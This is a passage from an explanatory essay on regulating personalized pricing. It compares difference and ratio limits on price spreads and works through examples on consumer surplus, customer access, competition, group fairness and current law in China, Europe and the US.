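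In each case, they fitted a demand curve, computed the prices a seller would choose under each limit, and added up the surpluses. Tighter limits raised consumer surplus and lowered both producer and total surplus, as in the theory. But they did not observe any company under such a rule, so the test shows what the model implies for plausible demand curves, not how real sellers would respond.

It was also unlikely to reveal the exception. For Coke and cake, they fitted logistic curves, which always have a monotone hazard rate. For the vaccine and the loans, they used logistic regressions that included customers' characteristics, and the resulting hazard rates fluctuate but mostly rise.

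The vaccine data show how much depends on the choice of demand curve. Slunge (2015), in *The Willingness to Pay for Vaccination against Tick-Borne Encephalitis*, asked unvaccinated people whether they would get vaccinated at one of five randomly chosen prices, from 100 to 1,000 kronor for three doses. The answers were hypothetical, but Slunge urged people to treat the question as real and got similar results from those who were certain of their answer and those who were not. In areas with a risk of the disease, 35% still said yes at 1,000 kronor. Nobody was asked about a higher price, so the shape of the curve above that point, including whether it has a long tail, comes from the logistic formula rather than from the survey answers.

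The model also fits the loans less well because it assumes one cost for all customers, whereas a lender expects to lose more on some borrowers than on others. Part of the spread in loan prices reflects this difference in risk, and a limit on the spread would restrict that part as well as the part that reflects willingness to pay.

Xu and colleagues write that on the real data the curve for the ratio limit lies above the one for the difference limit, and that this matches their theory. But their theorem and simulations show the opposite order. Xu's summary repeats the contradiction, with the two statements a few paragraphs apart.

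Their fitted parameters for Coke are enough to settle which is right. If the highest price is 1.20 in the units of that experiment, the seller's conditions give these results:

| Limit on the price of Coke | Lowest price | Consumer surplus | Producer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference limit, ε ≈ 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Ratio limit, γ ≈ 1.36 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.83 |

The difference limit does better, as the theorem requires. The mistake is most likely a slip in the wording or a swapped label, and it doesn't affect the proof.

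### Who gains and who stops buying

With evenly spread demand and ε = 0.6, only the fifth of customers with the highest willingness to pay gain from the rule. The middle three-fifths pay exactly what the product is worth to them, with or without the rule. The bottom fifth would buy the product without the rule but do not buy it under the rule.

This last change does not affect consumer surplus. Before the rule, these customers paid everything the product was worth to them, so their surplus was zero, and it is still zero when they buy nothing. Their lost purchases count only as part of the seller's loss.

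This is harder to accept because willingness to pay depends on income as well as taste. Someone who declines a vaccine at 500 kronor may need it as much as someone who accepts. In Slunge's survey, a household with 10,000 kronor more in monthly income was about 3 percentage points more likely to accept the offered price, other things being equal. Among low-income households in risk areas, only 15% were vaccinated.

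In *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) therefore measure access, the share of people who get the product, separately from the prices they pay. They point out that personalized prices can increase access by "pricing people into the market", since a seller who charges rich customers more can afford to charge poor ones less. They use the same vaccine survey as Xu and colleagues, but to illustrate the benefits of personalized prices. By their measure, the difference limit in the first example reduces access from 100% to 80%, and the ratio limit to 60%.

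*Fair Price Discrimination* (2023) argues that total consumer surplus should not be the only consideration. One test it suggests is that a buyer who values a product more should not envy the surplus of one who values it less. Both limits pass, because under them a buyer's surplus never falls as willingness to pay rises. But the customers who value the product least get nothing from a rule that passes this test.

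Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto (2024), in *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation*, study how to divide customers into segments to benefit poorer buyers most, giving more weight to those with a low willingness to pay. The seller sets one price for each segment. In the best arrangements, richer customers pay more than poorer ones, and the seller sometimes makes extra profit. A limit on the spread of prices works against this by restricting how much more the seller can charge richer customers.

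The objection is not decisive. Xu and colleagues worry that personalized pricing moves money from consumers to shareholders, who may be richer than even the buyers willing to pay the most. A limit could then reduce inequality overall while still excluding the poorest customers. The model doesn't include incomes, so it can't be used to test this. A regulator concerned about access would have to combine the limit with another measure, such as a subsidy. Slunge estimates that free vaccines would raise the vaccination rate in risk areas to around 78%, with a larger effect on low-income households.

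Other limits on prices can also exclude the customers who would pay the least. Xu later studied one with two colleagues at Duke University, Munagala and Shen. In *The Limits of Interval-Regulated Price Discrimination* (Munagala, Shen and Xu, 2024), a regulator fixes the interval in which prices must lie, and anyone who would pay less than its lower end cannot buy.

Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, find the same result when customers who cost the same to serve must face the same distribution of prices whichever group they belong to. This is conditional fairness with cost as the fair variable. The seller does best by matching each member of one group with a member of the other and charging both the same price. Customers who would pay a lot are matched with customers who would pay little, and the price is the most the first would pay, so their partners don't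 buy. When both partners' values are in the middle range, the seller charges the lower of the two, and the partner with the higher value keeps the difference.

The gains therefore go to buyers with middling values under Strack and Yang's rule and to those with the highest values under a limit on the spread. A limit on the spread also doesn't prevent discrimination between groups. If every woman would pay up to 0.8 and every man up to 0.2, a seller with ε = 0.6 could charge each group that full amount.

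## How the price limits fare under competition, imperfect data and current law

Xu and colleagues describe a monopolist that knows exactly what each customer would pay and charges that amount. Its customers gain nothing from buying, so a limit on its prices can't make them worse off. Real sellers have to estimate what customers would pay, and most have rivals, so their customers already gain something from buying, and a price limit could reduce that gain.

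### When the seller has to estimate

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested personalized prices at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service that then charged employers $99 a month. They first quoted random prices to nearly 8,000 prospective customers and used the companies' answers on the registration form to estimate how each would respond to a price. In a second experiment, revenue averaged $37.79 per prospective customer at a uniform price of $249 and $41.59 at personalized prices of up to $499. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level.

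Even with 133 pieces of information about each company, the personalized prices would have earned only 30% of the profit from perfect price discrimination. Dubé and Misra estimated how much surplus buyers kept.

| Pricing | Consumer surplus per prospective customer |
|---|---|
| Uniform, $249 | $105.35 |
| Uniform, $327 (the most profitable) | $95.22 |
| Personalized, no price above $499 | $93.28 |
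| Personalized, no cap | $71.41 |

Compared with the most profitable uniform price, personalized pricing reduced buyers' surplus by 25% without a cap and by only 2% with one. The capped prices still earned the seller 8% more than the uniform price. The 25% estimate is uncertain because about a quarter of the uncapped prices were above $399, the highest price in the first experiment, so customers' responses to those prices had to be extrapolated with a model.

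ZipRecruiter's cap restricted the level of prices. Xu and colleagues' limits restrict the spread instead, so a seller can comply partly by raising its lowest prices. That could reduce the savings for the 63% of companies that would have paid less under uncapped personalized pricing than under the $327 uniform price. Small companies with part-time staff were the most likely to benefit from personalized pricing.

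Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, show how much the split of gains between buyers and seller depends on what the seller knows. They consider every way of dividing customers into segments, with one price for each segment. Some division can produce a given split as long as buyers don't lose by buying, the seller earns at least what a uniform price would earn, and their combined gains don't exceed those available from trade.

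Munagala and colleagues illustrate this with a product that costs nothing to make. Half the customers would pay 5 and half would pay 1. A seller that knows only this charges everyone 5, earns 2.5 per customer on average and leaves buyers with no surplus. Suppose a platform identifies three-quarters of the customers who would pay 5 and puts the rest in a mixed segment with those who would pay 1. The seller charges 5 in the first segment. In the mixed segment it earns the same at a price of 1 as at 5, and Munagala and colleagues assume it chooses 1. Everyone buys, the seller still earns 2.5, and consumer surplus rises from 0 to 0.5.

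A limit on the spread would undo this. With a difference limit of 2, the seller could charge 3 and 1 and earn 1.75, or charge everyone 5 and earn 2.5 as before. It would choose 5, so half the customers would stop buying and consumer surplus would return to zero. The same happens under any difference limit below 4 and any ratio limit below 5.

Buyers can't count on such a helpful division arising by itself. Dubé and Misra tried 62 combinations of the information ZipRecruiter collected, and every one left buyers with less surplus than the most profitable uniform price did. The best combination left them with 87% as much. Restricting the data did not reliably help buyers, since some restricted combinations were worse for them than using all the data.

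A platform that controls the data could look for a good division that keeps prices within a narrow range. In another example from Munagala and colleagues, customers would pay at most 1, 4, 5 or 10, and a seller without further information charges everyone 10. By choosing what the seller learns, the platform can lead it to charge only 4 or 5. The seller still earns 3 per customer, and consumer surplus rises from 0 to 1.8. The 30% of customers who would pay only 1 still don't buy.

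### When sellers compete

*Algorithmic Pricing and Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) explains that better information lets a monopolist extract more from its customers but can make rivals compete harder. Each company can offer discounts to the customers most likely to switch, so a rule that limits discounts may protect the companies from competition.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2024) study such a rule in *Fairness Regulation of Prices in Competitive Markets*. Two companies sell in two markets, and each has loyal customers in one of them. Without regulation, each company charges more in the market where its customers are loyal than in the one where it is trying to win customers. The regulator limits the difference between each company's two prices, much as Xu and colleagues' difference limit does. A mild limit can benefit both companies and consumers when competition is intense,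 but it can strengthen the companies' market power when competition is weak, leading to high prices that hurt consumers.

They also find that regulating relative discounts can raise prices. Under monopoly, the ratio limit has the more predictable effect on buyers. The finding is a reason to doubt that this advantage holds under competition, although a limit on relative discounts is not quite the same as a limit on the ratio of markups. Yang and colleagues suggest combining a limit on the price difference with a price cap, which would stop companies from complying by raising all their prices.

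In HKU Business School's *The Dark Side of Algorithms* (2024), Xiao Lei, Pin Gao and Zongsen Yang warn that complete price fairness can encourage tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high without explicit agreement. To see one way this could happen, suppose that claims cost nothing and that an insurer has 100 loyal customers who each pay 10, and could win 20 of a rival's customers by offering them 7.

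| Rule | Price for loyal customers after the offer | Gain from new customers | Loss on loyal customers | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 140 | 0 | +140 |
| Difference limit of 2 | 9 | 140 | 100 | +40 |
| Same price for everyone | 7 | 140 | 300 | −160 |

If the insurer has to charge everyone the same price, undercutting the rival loses money, so both companies can keep their prices at 10. A moderate limit leaves the companies some reason to compete. This fits the three researchers' advice to restrict price discrimination instead of banning it. They expect a ban to do the most harm where products differ a lot, as insurance policies do. They think a ban can help consumers and make collusion harder where products are nearly identical, such as the same hotel room sold on several websites.

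Their real-world evidence is limited. Since 2022, British insurers have not been allowed to quote existing customers more to renew home or motor insurance than they would quote new customers. Soon afterwards, premiums had their biggest monthly rise in over eight years. But average quotes would also have risen if insurers had stopped offering introductory discounts, without colluding. The two studies of competition aren't fully independent either, since Gao and Yang worked on both.

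### When one group pays more

A limit on the spread still leaves room to charge one group more than another. Rules about groups address this directly.

Kallus and Zhou distinguish two fairness criteria for prices. Price parity requires the same distribution of prices in each group. The conditional version requires only that customers with the same characteristics pay the same price whichever group they belong to, which is conditional fairness applied to prices. Meeting the conditional version doesn't guarantee price parity. For example, The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, set its prices by postal code, and Asian customers faced higher prices as a result. If everyone in a postal code pays the same, such a scheme meets the conditional version with postal code as the fair variable.

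Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, study a monopolist that sets a price for each of two groups. They consider making the groups equal in price, in the share of people who buy, in average consumer surplus, or in the average willingness to pay of those who don't buy. They prove that even in simple settings a seller can't fully satisfy two of these at once. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a little price fairness increases total surplus, but too much can reduce it below its level without any fairness constraint.

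The following example shows both results. Two groups of customers are equally large, and the product costs nothing to make. Willingness to pay is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in the first group and from 0 to 3 in the second. Each surplus is the total for one customer from each group.

| Rule | Prices for the two groups | Shares who buy | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 and 1.50 | 50% and 50% | 1.63 | 4.88 |
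| Gap of at most 2 | 3.85 and 1.85 | 62% and 38% | 2.12 | 5.19 |
| Equal prices | 5.00 and 5.00 | 50% and 0% | 1.25 | 3.75 |

The moderate limit narrows the price gap between the groups but widens the gap in the share of each group that buys. If prices must be equal, the seller earns more by not selling to the second group at all.

In Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, a tighter limit always reduces total surplus. Without a limit, their seller already sells to everyone willing to cover the cost, so a limit can only exclude buyers. Here, half of each group does not buy the product even without a limit. Under the moderate limit, the first group gains as many buyers as the second loses. Total surplus rises because the new buyers are willing to pay between 3.85 and 5.00, while those who drop out are willing to pay only between 1.50 and 1.85. Whether a limit raises or lowers total surplus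 therefore depends on how well the seller could tell its customers apart before the limit applied.

Liu and Sun (2025), in *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, add a tolerance to the conditional rule. Among buyers with the same recorded characteristics, the prices for two groups may differ by at most δ. Buyers with different characteristics can still face very different prices, so this rule differs from a limit on the overall spread of prices.

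The seller in their model can't observe a buyer's true group, and a buyer can pretend to belong to the other one at some cost. Liu and Sun mention Black homeowners who received much higher valuations after asking white friends to stand in for them when an appraiser visited. Buyers have no reason to pretend if they can see that it would cost more than the price gap. The seller first charges both groups the same price while it learns about demand, then personalizes prices within the tolerance.

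Liu and Sun also found that minority applicants for US mortgages tended to pay higher interest rates than other applicants with the same recorded characteristics. They call this discrimination, though some of the gap could reflect differences in risk that the records don't contain. On these data, they measured how much less revenue their method earned than a seller that already knew everything about demand, and this loss was 35% smaller than a benchmark method's. The result covers only the lender's revenue and doesn't show that borrowers gained.

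A rule's effects also depend on whether it covers the prices a seller quotes or the prices people pay. Strack and Yang find that extending their equal-prices rule from quotes to completed purchases benefits the group that values the product more and hurts the other group, which may be the one the rule was meant to protect.

### What current law requires

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires companies to make automated decisions transparent and fair. It forbids "unreasonable" differences in price but doesn't specify how large a difference is unreasonable. The law predates Xu and colleagues' paper.

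Chinese agencies announced stricter rules for online platforms on 7 January 2026. According to Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026), platforms may not use data profiling to offer different users different prices for the same goods or services. As the article describes it, the ban allows no price spread. The article also quotes the outlet Tide News, which called for clearer criteria to separate illegal price discrimination from ordinary promotions.

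European and American rules rely mainly on disclosure and on bans tied to particular traits. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive, as amended in 2019, requires online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalize a price, but not how much this changed the price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price.

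The bans allow no difference on the grounds they cover. Liu and Sun note that the European Court of Justice has ruled against insurance prices that differ purely because of gender. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and other traits, and New York and California have banned price differences based on gender.

None of these laws sets a permitted spread greater than zero. The British insurance rule comes closest, but its limit is zero and applies in one direction only, since insurers may still charge existing customers less than new ones. Xu and colleagues' proposal would therefore be new in law. The examples above suggest why a limit above zero could be useful. A moderate limit preserved some competition between insurers and kept the poorer group in the market, while requiring equal prices did neither.

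### What an inspector would need

In 2021, a Chinese court ordered the travel company Trip.com to compensate a customer named Hu, who had paid nearly 2,900 yuan for a hotel room listed on the invoice at just under 1,400. Comparing those two prices was enough for the court, but an inspector checking whether a company had broken a limit on the spread of its prices would also need the prices quoted to other customers, including those who didn't buy.

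Applying the ratio limit would also require knowing the seller's cost. Suppose two guests paid 2,900 and 1,400 yuan for the same room. If the room cost the seller 500 yuan, the higher markup would be about 2.7 times the lower one. If it cost 1,000, the ratio would be 4.75. With a limit of 3, the same two prices would be legal at the lower cost and illegal at the higher one.

Lending regulators already deal with costs that vary between customers. Strack and Yang describe a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau investigation into how often Wells Fargo gave female and Black applicants discounts from the interest rate calculated from their credit risk. A regulator can use that rate as a baseline for each borrower, but most retail products have no such baseline.

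Sellers can also hide differences outside the listed price. Guo Ru, a product manager at a Chinese internet company, told Sixth Tone that platforms might show everyone the same price but give new users larger coupons. Guo also said most price discrimination already works by recommending products that suit what a user seems willing to pay. An inspector could subtract the coupons, but checking the recommendations would require deciding which products are similar enough to compare. A rule that covers only identical products would not apply to these recommendations.

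Timing is another difficulty, because airlines and ride-hailing companies change their prices as demand changes. Two passengers who book an hour apart may pay different fares even if the airline knows nothing about either of them. Xu and colleagues' model covers a single period, so a regulator would have to decide how close in time two quotes must be for the limit to apply. Sampling quotes could prove a violation if two of them differed by more than the limit allows, but it couldn't prove compliance, because the limit depends on the highest and lowest prices, which a sample may miss.

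Checking whether buyers are better off is a separate task that may not require the whole demand curve. In *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) calculate the smallest and largest changes in consumer surplus consistent with the prices and quantities before and after a monopolist starts to price discriminate. They assume that demand stays the same and the seller chooses the most profitable prices.

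Suppose a seller with no production costs sold 100 units at 10, and now sells 120 at 6 to one segment and 30 at 12 to another. The second segment brings in 360. If more than 36 of its customers would buy at 10, the seller would earn more by charging them 10, so at most 36 of the original 100 buyers belong to that segment. The other 64 or more now save 4 each, at least 256 in total. By the same reasoning, at any price *p* between 10 and 12, at most 360/*p* customers in the second segment would buy. This limits their loss to 360 · ln(12/10), or about 66. Buyers as a whole therefore gain at least 190.

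A regulator could use this method to decide which cases to examine further. If the lowest possible change is negative and the highest is positive, the regulator can't tell from the sales data alone whether buyers gained or lost, and would still have to estimate demand.
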